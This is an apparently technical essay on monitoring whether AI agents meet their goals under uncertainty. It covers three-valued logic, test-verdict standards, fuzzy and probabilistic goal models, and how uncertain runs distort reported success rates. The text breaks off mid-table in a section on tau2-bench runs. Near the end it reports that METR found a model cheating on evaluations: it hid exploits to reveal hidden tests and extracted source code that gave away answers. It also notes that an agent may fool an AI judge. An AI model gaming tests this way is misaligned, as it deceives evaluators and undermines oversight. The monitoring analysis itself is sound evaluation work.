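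Conditional goals, such as "if p then q, otherwise r", usually cause the problem, because p being true helps satisfy one half and makes the other harder to satisfy. The monitor can limit the full check to leaves like p. If two such leaves are uncertain, it needs four passes through the tree, one for each combination of true and false, however many other leaves are uncertain.

A designer can also reword the goal by adding "OR (q AND r)" to the formula above. This doesn't change the formula's meaning in ordinary logic, but under Kleene's tables the goal is now satisfied when q and r are. Two logically equivalent versions of a goal can thus get different statuses.

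Facts that link different leaves cause the same loss. If a record shows that exactly one of the two cameras in Damera and Baras's example is running, Kleene's OR still gives uncertain, because each camera's status is uncertain. The full check gives satisfied if it excludes the cases where both cameras are running or neither is.

If the leaf statuses are correct, these errors can only leave a parent goal uncertain unnecessarily. The tables never wrongly mark it as satisfied or violated.

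### The rules in two published standards

TTCN-3 is a language for testing telecom equipment and other systems that communicate. A test can consist of several components that run in parallel, and in the edition of the standard by ETSI (2021), each component keeps its own verdict, which starts as "none". When a component makes a new finding, it updates its verdict according to fixed rules:

| Current verdict | New finding: pass | New finding: inconclusive | New finding: fail |
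|---|---|---|---|
| none | pass | inconclusive | fail |
| pass | pass | inconclusive | fail |
| inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | fail |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

After the first finding, a verdict can only stay the same or get worse. When a component finishes, its verdict updates the whole test's verdict by the same rules. Apart from "none", these rules are Kleene's AND, applied to one finding at a time.

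An engineer who borrows these rules for an agent has to be careful about time. A later pass never changes an inconclusive verdict, because the rules treat the two as findings about different things. If the monitor reported E as inconclusive on the first evening, the verdict would stay inconclusive even after the money arrived on day three. A pending goal therefore needs its own status, and only the goal's final value should go into the verdict.

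The overwriting rules also have no OR. If a test reports a fail when the email bounces, the test stays failed even if the customer then answers the phone. The test has to compute C in ordinary code first and report only the result.

A component can attach a reason to its verdict. The test system keeps only the reason for the latest verdict and logs it when the component ends. If the verdict changes from inconclusive to fail, the reason for the inconclusive verdict is lost.

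A fifth verdict, "error", covers faults in the test itself, such as running past a time limit. Only the test system can set it, and no other verdict can replace it. ETSI's *TTCN-3 standards* lists a newer edition from 2024, and ETSI put another to a vote of its members in July 2025, so current tools may follow later rules.

XCCDF has a richer set of results, and a single rule can combine several checks with AND, OR and NOT. For "pass", "fail", "unknown" and "error", its tables match Kleene's if both "unknown" and "error" count as uncertain. But "not checked" and "not applicable" are neutral, so the parent takes the result of the other check. Pass AND not checked is therefore a pass, and fail OR not checked is a fail. This contradicts the standard's text, under which an AND passes only if all of its parts pass, but the standard requires tools to use the table.

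The next table compares the rules for combining a satisfied subgoal with a second subgoal under AND. In TTCN-3, an unchecked subgoal is one whose component never sets a verdict.

| The other subgoal | Kleene | TTCN-3 | XCCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| violated | violated | fail | fail |
| uncertain after a check | uncertain | inconclusive | unknown or error |
| unchecked | uncertain | pass | pass |
| not applicable | no rule | no separate verdict | pass |

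The third row matters most for agents. Suppose the refund agent met every other goal, but the shop never set up a check for D. Kleene's tables make the root uncertain, but both standards would pass it. If the shop later adds the check and finds a false statement, the root changes from pass to fail under the standards, a reversal that Kleene's tables prevent. The neutral rule can also produce a false failure under OR. If the email bounces and the shop doesn't check the phone call, XCCDF's table makes C a fail, although the customer may have taken the call.

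Neutral results are convenient for a checklist that must run on many scanners. An XCCDF rule can combine an automatic check with a questionnaire for a person, and a scanner that doesn't support questionnaires can still return a result from the automatic check. Anyone who sees a pass then has to look at the individual checks to find out how much of the rule was tested. This affects many people, because ISO and IEC adopted XCCDF, which NIST wrote, as an international standard in 2013.

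### Subgoals that do not apply

The neutral rule is right for "not applicable", as two variations on the refund illustrate. In the first, the customer chooses store credit, so E, about money reaching her bank, doesn't apply. The agent meets all the other goals. In the second, she never gave a phone number, so C2 doesn't apply, and the email bounces as before.

| How the monitor counts "not applicable" | Root, with E not applicable | C, with C2 not applicable |
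|---|---|---|
| As uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| As satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| As neutral | satisfied | violated |

Counting it as uncertain leaves both parents unresolved forever, because there is no missing evidence to find. Counting it as satisfied gives the root the right status by chance, but it also makes C satisfied even though nobody told the customer anything. The neutral rule gives both parents the right status.

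If none of the subgoals apply, the parent doesn't apply either, and XCCDF's tables give that result. A program that deletes the subgoals that don't apply and takes the AND of the rest may return "satisfied" for an empty list, so the designer has to handle this case separately. If the monitor can't tell whether a subgoal applies, the subgoal is uncertain and is combined with the others using Kleene's tables as usual.

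### Goal models at runtime

Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do, use trees of AND and OR goals, called goal models, as a standard tool. The root of the tree is something people want from the system, and each level below lists ways or steps to achieve the goals above it. Analysts use these models to compare designs before anyone writes the software.

In *Runtime Goal Models*, Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues argue that a design model needs more detail before it can support monitoring. One of their examples is a meeting scheduler that can collect people's timetables by email. The email goal has two subgoals, "mail sent" and "response processed". The model sets no order between them, so a run that processed a reply before sending the mail would comply with the model. It has only one node for "mail sent", although each participant needs a separate mail. The node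 also has no state, so it can't record that one mail is on hold while another is going out.

To fix this, an analyst adds an expression to each parent that specifies the order and number of its subgoals. The expression for collecting timetables allows two plans: email the participants and call them if that fails, or retrieve their online calendars. During a run, the monitor builds a second tree with a node for each actual mail or call. Each node is running, waiting, succeeded or failed. When a task changes state, the monitor updates its parent:

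1. If the subgoals' events so far form a complete sequence that the expression allows, the parent has succeeded.
2. If no allowed sequence starts with these events, the parent has failed.
3. Otherwise, the parent is still running or waiting.

The monitor then repeats these steps one level up.

In one scenario, an email fails, so the email goal fails. The timetable goal keeps running because the expression allows a phone call next, and it succeeds when the call does. The root goal is still running then because nobody has chosen a time or place for the meeting. The refund's goal C could use the same kind of expression, with a phone call as the fallback for a bounced email.

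Separate nodes for separate events also matter for A. If the refund agent serves many customers, an identity check for one must not count for another. Dalpiaz and colleagues limit each ordering rule to tasks that serve the same instance of a goal. For example, retrieving calendars for one meeting doesn't allow the system to book a convention centre for a different one.

In XCCDF, too, a rule may apply to multiple instances, such as a firewall's three network interfaces. The scanner can report each interface separately or combine the results with AND, in which case the rule fails if any interface fails.

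In a runtime goal model, a goal fails if the run departs from the plan, even when Kleene's OR would count the goal as satisfied. For example, if an organiser phones the participants without emailing them first, as planned, the timetable goal fails even if she gets every timetable. An analyst who cares only about the outcome should therefore write an expression that allows the alternatives in any order.

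The states cover only some kinds of uncertainty. "Running" and "waiting" both correspond to pending, but there is no state for unobserved or undecided, because the method assumes that the monitor receives events about each task in order. If the phone desk never reports the end of its call, C2 stays running indefinitely. The method also can't correct a mistake, because later events can't reopen a goal that has succeeded or failed.

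Dalpiaz and colleagues illustrate their method with four scenarios and a small program that checks whether an expression allows a given sequence. They leave a full implementation and scalability tests to future work.

### When the subgoals do not add up to the goal

Dalpiaz and colleagues count an AND goal as fulfilled if all of its subgoals are fulfilled. This is true by definition in their model, but in practice, fulfilling every subgoal achieves what people wanted only if the list of subgoals is complete.

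Suppose all five of the refund's subgoals are satisfied, but the agent also cancelled a second order that the customer wanted to keep. The root goal is satisfied if it means only that A to E hold, but violated if it means that the shop handled her request properly. More evidence about the leaves can't reveal the problem, because every leaf status is already correct.

An OR can also be incomplete. In the meeting scheduler, the stakeholders removed text messages as a way to collect timetables because of privacy concerns. If an organiser texted the participants anyway and received all their timetables, the model would have no task for what she did, so her texts couldn't make the timetable goal succeed.

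Decompositions can also include steps that are not always needed. Dalpiaz and colleagues describe a model of a cash machine in which "put in cash" is one of the steps for starting the machine. The step is unnecessary if the machine already holds enough money, but under a literal AND the machine would not count as started without it.

Each mistake puts one of the two settled statuses at risk and leaves the other reliable, as long as the leaf statuses are correct and the tree has no other mistakes:

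| Mistake in the decomposition | Parent status that may be wrong | Parent status that is still reliable |
|---|---|---|
| An AND lacks a required subgoal | satisfied | violated |
| An AND includes an unnecessary subgoal | violated | satisfied |
| An OR lacks an alternative | violated | satisfied |
| An OR includes an alternative that isn't sufficient | satisfied | violated |

A shop with an unfinished list of requirements can therefore still act on violations, provided each item on the list is necessary, but it should be more careful about acting on a "satisfied" status.

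One remedy is to add a subgoal such as "the agent changed nothing else in the account", which a program can check by comparing the account before and after the run. This would catch the cancelled order but not harm outside the shop's records, and nobody can list every way a refund might go wrong.

The shop can also check the parent directly by sampling refunds whose subgoals were all satisfied and having people review each case as a whole, if possible by asking the customer. If 6 out of 200 went wrong, the estimated rate is 3%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Reading those six cases also shows which subgoals are missing. Until the shop has done this review, it would be more accurate to label the root "all five refund checks passed" than "refund handled correctly".

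## Degrees, probabilities and conflicting evidence

An "uncertain" leaf enters Kleene's tables as a 0, whatever lies behind it. It is tempting to replace the label with a finer number such as 0.5, but people use 0.5 for at least three different situations, and the refund can illustrate all of them:

- A goal met in part. Suppose the shop owes the customer $100 and sends it as two transfers of $50, but only one reaches her bank within the five days. E is then half met.
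- A goal whose status is unknown. The monitor has no call records for C2, so it has no evidence either way.
- A goal with evidence on both sides. For D, one paragraph of the shop's policy supports the agent's statement about loyalty points and another contradicts it.

The shop should respond to these cases by sending the rest of the money, fetching the call records, and asking whoever wrote the policy what it means. A dashboard that showed 0.5 for all three would not help the shop choose between them. The half-paid refund violates E as worded, and it isn't uncertain, because everyone knows what happened.

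### Goals met in part

A utility function turns what the monitor measures into a number from 0 (not met at all) to 1 (fully met). For E, it could be the share of the money that arrived on time, which gives 0.5 for the half-paid refund. It could instead depend on when the money arrives, staying at 1 through day five and then falling linearly to 0 on day ten. A full refund on day six would then score 0.8.

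*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) presents a language for writing requirements of this kind for systems that adapt to changing surroundings. One example is a smart office that must synchronise the contacts on Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. If the network goes down, the system breaks that requirement. The relaxed version requires it to start "as early as possible" after she arrives and to repeat at intervals "as close as possible to" 30 minutes. Engineers relax only the requirements that need not be met exactly. For the refund agent, they might relax the speed of the payment but not the identity check.

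RELAX gets its degrees from fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong partly to a set. In one example, the number 2 belongs fully to the set "roughly 2", and membership falls to zero at 1.5 and 2.5. If membership rises in a straight line from 1.5 to 2, then 1.75 has a degree of 0.5. For "as early as possible", the degree is 1 if the event happens at once and falls with delay, but never reaches 0. A monitor that used only this operator could never report a violation, however late the refund was, so the shop would still need a cut-off.

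A degree of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance. Whittle and colleagues considered a probabilistic logic and rejected it for this reason. Probabilities could express the chance that the refund arrives on each day, but not whether day six is early enough. A degree also need not involve any doubt. The customer with one transfer of $50 has half her money for certain, while a customer with a 50% chance of the full $100 will get either $100 or nothing.

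*Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, by Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos, separates the probability of an outcome from its value. Each action in the models has several possible outcomes, and each outcome has a probability and a separate value for each quality people care about, such as cost or efficiency. In the paper's example, a researcher applies for travel money on a paper form. She may submit it smoothly, she may submit it with problems, or the form may be lost. The first two outcomes both count as submitting the form, but they can have different values for efficiency. A program looks for the plan with the best expected value.

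A degree of satisfaction needs a unit. Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos (2024), in *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models*, review earlier measures using the goal that an ambulance reaches an accident within 15 minutes of the call. A score of 0.5 might mean that ambulances arrive in time for half the calls, that one ambulance covers half the distance in 15 minutes, or that half the people concerned think the goal is met. They propose measuring the effort still needed to meet the goal in full. This allows different kinds of goals to be compared, such as a kilometre of road and the brightness of its street lamps. For the half-paid refund, the remaining effort is one transfer, which is probably more useful for the shop to know than any score.

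Degrees also combine by their own rules. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies RELAX to a rover that must have enough braking power. This goal has two required subgoals, one for friction and one for tyre pressure. The degree for friction falls from 1 at a reading of 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, and the degree for tyre pressure falls from 1 at 221 kilopascals to 0 at 14 kilopascals above or below that. An AND takes the smaller degree and an OR takes the larger. With readings of 1.8 newtons and 217.5 kilopascals, the degrees are 0.6 and 0.75, so the AND gives 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the braking goal counts as met.

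These methods all need a reading. If the friction sensor breaks, the monitor has no degree to report, so it still needs the value "uncertain". RELAX at least makes such gaps easier to find in advance, because the engineer has to list the facts that matter, the facts the system can observe, and how the two are related. An engineer who did this for C2 would have noticed that nothing the system can observe shows whether the customer answered the phone.

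### Evidence on both sides

C2 and D are both uncertain on the first evening, although the monitor has no evidence about one and contradictory evidence about the other. Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Reasoning with Goal Models*, separate these cases by giving every goal two labels. One records the evidence that the goal is satisfied and the other the evidence that it is denied, and each can be full, partial or none. The refund's open and settled leaves might look like this:

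| Goal | Evidence of satisfaction | Evidence of denial | Three-valued status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identity check | full | none | satisfied |
| B: correct refund in the database | full | none | satisfied |
| C1: email | none | full | violated |
| C2: phone call | none | none | uncertain |
| D: true statements | partial | partial | uncertain |
| E: money in the bank | partial | none | uncertain |

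E has partial evidence of satisfaction because the payment provider has accepted the transfer.

An AND takes the weakest evidence of satisfaction among its subgoals and the strongest evidence of denial. An OR does the opposite. C therefore has no evidence on either side, since the bounced email counts against C only if the phone call failed too. The root has no evidence of satisfaction, because C has none, and partial evidence of denial, because D has some. A manager can see from this that something may already have gone wrong and that D is worth checking first, whereas three-valued monitoring would only mark the root as uncertain.

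Giorgini and colleagues define a weak conflict as some evidence both for and against a goal's satisfaction, and a strong conflict as full evidence both for and against it. D is a weak conflict. If a clearly worded goal has a strong conflict, either some of the evidence or the goal tree must be wrong, and collecting more of the same evidence won't fix it. The status should stay uncertain, with the reason "undecided" and both pieces of evidence attached, until somebody finds the mistake.

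The method also covers links weaker than AND and OR. A goal can contribute to another without guaranteeing it, as better cars contribute to customer loyalty, or count against another. These links can form loops. The algorithm applies the rules repeatedly until no label changes, and it always stops because labels can only rise. With *n* goals it needs at most 6*n* + 1 rounds, and in tests on a model of a car manufacturer it needed no more than five.

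Because labels only rise, new evidence can create a conflict but can't remove one. If the shop discovers that one of the two policy paragraphs is out of date, somebody has to delete that input and rerun the algorithm.

There is also a numerical version, in which the labels for satisfaction and denial measure the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1. Two of the experiments on the car manufacturer differed only in whether the yen rises. Without the rise, the goal of a higher return on investment ended with 0 for satisfaction and 0.4 for denial. The rise increased satisfaction to 0.8 and left denial at 0.4. The version without numbers showed only that there was partial evidence on both sides.

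Giorgini and colleagues interpret these numbers as probabilities, but 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1.2, and the probabilities that a goal succeeds and that it fails can't add up to more than 1. It is safer to read the numbers as the strength of the evidence for each outcome. They also depend on the link weights that a modeller chose for a fictitious goal model of General Motors.

### Probabilities and accumulated error

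Sometimes the monitor does have a real probability that a goal was met. For example, the shop may have tested the thresholds on a judge's scores against labelled chats and found that 95% of its "satisfied" verdicts are right. The probability for a parent goal then depends on whether the subgoals tend to fail in the same runs. If nobody knows, the monitor can still put limits on it. For *n* subgoals with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

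- An AND lies between max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest p.
- An OR lies between the largest p and min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The lower limit for AND comes from adding up the chances of failure. If each of five required goals fails in 5% of runs, then at most 25% of runs contain a failure, so all five goals hold in at least 75%. The figure is exactly 75% if no two goals fail in the same run, and 95% if they always fail together, because the same 5% of runs then contain every failure. If the failures are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

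The gap grows with the number of required goals, each met with probability 0.95:

| Required goals | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Now suppose the monitor labels each of the five goals "satisfied" because 0.95 is good enough, and then combines the labels. The root is also labelled "satisfied", with no sign that it may be wrong a quarter of the time, because the labels omit the 5% chance of error at each leaf. Kleene's tables assume that settled leaves are correct, so the problem comes from the labelling rather than the tables.

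A shop that wants to be wrong about the root at most 5% of the time can instead allow each of the five leaves an error of 1%. The total error is then at most 5%, whether or not the leaves' errors coincide, but more leaves will stay uncertain.

Multiplying the probabilities gives one number instead of a range, but it assumes independence. If one AI judge assesses all five goals, its mistakes probably coincide to some extent, since a confident agent may fool it about several goals at once. Assuming independence then makes the estimate too low for an AND and too high for an OR. For example, if the probabilities that the email and the phone call succeeded are 0.7 and 0.6, independence gives 0.88 for the OR, but the true figure could be as low as 0.7.

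Taking the minimum, as fuzzy logic does, is worse for an AND of probabilities. If each goal has a 0.95 probability of being satisfied, the minimum is 0.95 for five goals or for twenty, which is correct only if the goals all fail together.

### Opinions built from counts

A single probability also does not show how much evidence it is based on. An estimate of 0.5 may come from a long record with equal numbers of successes and failures, or from no record at all. Subjective logic addresses this by "expressing uncertainty about the probability values themselves" (Jøsang, 2013, *Subjective Logic*). Jøsang had introduced its basic unit, the opinion, in the earlier *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1.

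The three parts can come from counts. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it:

- b = r / (r + s + W)
- d = s / (r + s + W)
- u = W / (r + s + W)

W determines how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in, and it is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. An opinion also has a base rate *a*, the probability that one would assume without any evidence. The expected probability is b + a·u. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, different records give these opinions:

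| For | Against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Three of the rows have an expected probability of 0.50, and only the opinion distinguishes them. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls a lack of evidence "vacuity", as in the first row, and conflicting evidence "dissonance", as in the last two.

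For the refund, the eight observations might be recordings of earlier calls that the agent requested, all of them answered. The opinion is then about how often the phone desk reaches people. It is relevant to C2, but it can't establish that this customer answered. Even a lot of evidence may leave the single case open. With 40 calls answered and 40 missed, *u* is almost 0, but the probability that she answered is still about one half. A monitor should therefore not report a settled status just because *u* is low.

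The counts can overstate the evidence when the observations are not independent. If the shop runs the same judge eight times on the same chat and gets eight passes, it has closer to one observation than eight. The choice of W also matters when there are few observations. With W = 10 instead of 2, eight successes and no failures would give a belief of 0.44 instead of 0.80.

### Opinions that change during a run

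*Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) combines opinions with linear temporal logic (LTL). In Subjective LTL, the agent has an opinion at each step about a fact such as "there is an obstacle ahead", instead of a plain true or false value, and the monitor merges these opinions as the run goes on. It reports an "eventually" property as "satisfied" once the merged opinion is favourable enough, and an "always" property as "refuted" once the merged opinion is unfavourable enough. Until then, the verdict is "inconclusive".

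The designer chooses what counts as enough, such as high belief with low uncertainty, a clear margin between belief and disbelief, or a minimum expected probability. The designer also chooses how to merge the opinions. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence as if every observation were independent, while other methods are more sensitive to disagreement.

Herd and colleagues tried three such methods on two invented traces of 80 steps, with a threshold of 0.8 for belief. In the first trace, an agent gradually gathers evidence of an obstacle and later gets evidence against it. The monitor found "eventually, there is an obstacle" satisfied under all three methods, at step 55 with cumulative fusion and earlier with the other two. In the second trace, an agent is confident that its situation is safe, apart from a brief drop in confidence of the kind that a misread camera image might cause. The drop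 led the monitor to refute "always safe" under consensus and compromise fusion, but not under the other two methods.

So the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on a setting. Herd and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a designer can choose how tolerant the monitor is of sensor glitches. That is reasonable for noisy perception, but it would be a bad way to monitor "the shop never refunds more than the price". If 79 payments are correct and one is too large, adding up the evidence gives a belief of 79/82, or 0.96, that the shop follows the rule. A monitor that reports a violation only when disbelief is high would not report the overpayment, although a single overpayment violates the goal.

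In the demonstration, Herd and colleagues counted any belief below 0.8 as refuting "always" to make the charts easier to read. This rule is crude, because even an agent with no evidence would refute "always". The logic also leaves out "until", which goal A needs. Nobody has yet shown how the logic performs on a real system, and Herd and colleagues call doing so an important next step.

### Numbers or three plain statuses

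The best argument for keeping only three statuses is that people can check them. If the monitor reports B as satisfied, anyone with access to the database can look at the row and the order. To check a figure of 0.83, they would need the model that produced it, its data, and some reason to think that this refund resembles the refunds in that data.

*Supporting Early Decision-Making in the Presence of Uncertainty*, a paper on goal models, points out that the statistics needed for probabilities are typically unavailable while people are still designing a system. It therefore represents the designer's uncertainty as a set of possibilities that she can narrow down later. A designer who has to give a probability without data will make one up, and once it has been multiplied with others, nobody can tell that it wasn't measured.

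But three statuses can't rank cases that have the same status. If a shop has 300 uncertain refunds and time to review 30, it needs at least a rough score to start with those most likely to have gone wrong. A wrong score does less damage here than in a verdict, because the worst outcome is a poorly ordered queue. Plain statuses also can't carry small errors up a goal tree, which seems to me a serious defect when the root has many judged leaves.

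A monitor can keep both a goal's degree and its status. Langford and colleagues compute degrees for the rover's friction and tyre pressure and convert them into a status at the parent goal. Herd and colleagues keep full opinions during the run and convert the merged opinion into a verdict. Both designs end with a status that a program can act on, but the rover discards the degree after conversion, so higher up the tree a braking goal that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. Storing the degree with the status would avoid this.

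The monitor can store a probability range for each leaf. A leaf with a measured error rate gets a narrow range or a single number, and a leaf without evidence gets 0 to 1, so nobody has to invent a figure. The monitor then calculates the root's range using the limits for AND and OR, and applies a threshold only at the root.

Suppose the five days are over. A, B and E each have a probability of 0.99. Someone has clarified the policy, and a judge that the shop has tested now gives D a probability of 0.95. C still ranges from 0 to 1 because the phone records are missing, so the root ranges from 0 to 0.95 and its status is uncertain. If the records arrive and raise C to 0.99, the root's range narrows to between 0.91 and 0.95. A shop that requires at least 0.90 can report the refund as satisfied, but one that requires 0.95 has to check D more carefully first. If the records instead show that nobody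 answered, the root's upper limit drops to nearly 0 and the refund is violated.

The half-paid refund needs a separate field for its degree. E is almost certainly violated, the degree is 0.5, and the shop still owes the customer $50.

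## Reporting results that include uncertain goals

After reading about one refund, a manager will ask how often the agent gets refunds right. Suppose the root goal is satisfied in 700 of the shop's 1,000 runs, violated in 80 and uncertain in 220. Coverage, the share of runs in which the goal is either satisfied or violated, is 78%. The success rate depends on how the report treats the uncertain 22%.

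### Four success rates from the same runs

| Treatment of the 220 uncertain runs | Success rate | Assumption about those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as violated | 70% (700 of 1,000) | The agent failed in all of them |
| Count each as half a success | 81% (810 of 1,000) | The agent succeeded in exactly half of them |
| Drop them | 89.7% (700 of 780) | The agent succeeded as often as in the settled runs |
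| Count them as satisfied | 92% (920 of 1,000) | The agent succeeded in all of them |

Without more evidence, the shop knows only that the rate is between 70% and 92%. The gap between these limits always equals the uncertain share, so collecting more runs of the same kind won't narrow it. The range also covers only these 1,000 runs. To estimate the agent's long-run rate, the shop has to allow for chance in which customers wrote in, which widens the range to about 67% to 94%.

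Dropping the uncertain runs can bias the reported failure rate, because the agent's failure rate in those runs often differs from its rate in the others. A refund tends to be uncertain when the email bounced and the outcome depends on the phone desk. Customers with a dead email address may also be harder to reach by phone, so the agent has probably failed more often in these runs.

Pending goals cause a worse distortion. Suppose the shop writes its report on day three. For some customers the money has arrived, so E is satisfied. For all the others E is pending, because it can't be violated before the end of day five. Dropping the pending runs gives E a success rate of 100%, however bad the agent is. For an "always" goal the error is the opposite, because a run can violate the goal at once but can satisfy it only by ending. The shop can avoid both errors by including only the refunds that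 began more than five days before the report. That rule also drops runs, but by their start date, which doesn't depend on how they turned out.

### Auditing a random sample

The shop can replace the assumption with evidence by checking a sample. Suppose it picks 50 of the 220 uncertain runs at random, and reviewers settle all 50 by calling the customers and fetching the phone records. They find that the agent succeeded in 30, or 60%. If that share holds for all 220, the agent succeeded in about 132 of them, and the overall success rate is (700 + 132) / 1,000, or 83.2%.

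A sample of 50 leaves some doubt. For a share p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, recommends this interval for yes-or-no results because it stays accurate for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. With 30 successes in 50, it runs from 46.2% to 72.4%. Applied to the 220 runs, that is 102 to 159 successes, so the overall rate is between 80.2% and 85.9%. This is slightly too cautious, because the formula ignores the fact that the reviewers have already seen almost a quarter of the 220.

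The audit has cut the range from 22 points to about 6, and it shows that the 89.7% from dropping the uncertain runs was too high. The audit works only if reviewers choose cases at random, because results from the 50 easiest cases would apply only to easy cases.

Reviewers may be unable to settle some of the sampled runs, even after careful review. Suppose they find 26 successes and 14 failures and can't settle the other 10. The share of successes in the sample is then between 52% and 72%. If we take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 52% and the upper end of the interval for 72%, the overall rate is between about 78% and 88%.

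The 700 runs marked satisfied also need an audit. If 5% of them are marked wrongly, the agent failed in another 35 runs, and the estimate falls from 83.2% to 79.7%, which is below the lower end of the interval.

### How a testing framework turns labels into numbers

Often the software applies a default treatment, so nobody at the shop chooses one. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* and *Custom Scorers* describe Inspect's rules. The last column shows what the success rate would be if the shop's monitor applied each treatment to all 220 uncertain runs.

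| What the scorer records | Value | Counts in the average? | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCORRECT: a wrong or unusable answer | 0 | yes | 70% |
| NOANSWER: nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal | 0 | yes | 70% |
| PARTIAL: a partly correct answer | 0.5 | yes | 81% |
| Unscored: the scorer expected a verdict but couldn't get one | none | no | 89.7% |
| Error: the scoring itself broke down | none | no | 89.7% |

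Inspect counts the tested model's answer as incorrect if it is in the wrong format, but leaves the run unscored if the AI judge's verdict is unreadable. This is fair to the model, but an unreliable judge can change the success rate by leaving runs unscored, even if none of its verdicts change. *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one unreadable verdict, where the accuracy is 1/2. If the error had occurred while the model was still working, and an optional setting had made the scorer grade the unfinished attempt as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

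Inspect reports how many cases it scored and how many it left unscored, and can store a reason with each. A case outside a scorer's scope, such as an essay question for a scorer that tests code, gets no entry, much like "not applicable". When a test repeats each case, Inspect by default averages the repeats before counting cases, which loses some of this detail. A case with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt becomes fully correct and counts as scored, so the published coverage is 100% although half of the attempts have no verdict. The averaging also turns NOANSWER into a plain 0.

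Inspect's default conversion turns any word it doesn't recognise into 0. *Custom Scorers* gives "pass" as an example. A designer whose monitor returns "satisfied", "uncertain" and "violated" without supplying a conversion would get a success rate of zero. Inspect's frequency metric avoids the problem by reporting the share of each label. Several scorers in NVIDIA's evaluation software use a similar solution, returning one value for whether an answer is correct and another for whether the scorer could read it.

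### When people disagree about what counts as success

A headline figure can also move a lot when there is plenty of evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes how difficult a task a model can manage, with difficulty expressed as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

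1. Estimate how long a skilled person takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software.
2. Run the model six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

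METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts these runs:

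| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The three treatments match three of those for the refund runs, but the cheating runs aren't uncertain, because METR's reviewers could see what the model did. The dispute is about whether an answer that passes the tests by forbidden means should count, and more logs wouldn't settle it. A monitor would do better to split the goal in two. When the exploit works, "the output passes the tests" is satisfied and "the agent followed the task's rules" is violated, so the AND of the two is violated.

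Nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives a model that took a shortcut the same score as one that didn't know what to do, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its competitors.

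The same measure also omits failed human attempts, because METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it. If someone works for ten hours and gives up, leaving out that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So consistently leaving out the same kind of result can distort a figure's level while barely changing its trend.

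### What 456 runs can establish

Huang shows how much a success rate can leave out about what an agent did. The experiment used 456 published runs from the phone company tasks of tau2-bench, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, so the counts are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging today's agents.

The benchmark's own check looks at the outcome. Huang then added three other methods:

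- A rule checker tests each run against twenty rules taken from the company's policy, such as "never restore a line after a record has shown that its contract ended".
- A support check looks for actions that contradict what the agent itself had read.
- An early-warning monitor learns from the benchmark's labels which runs tend to fail.

| Method | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far by any method |
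|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own check | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 407 |

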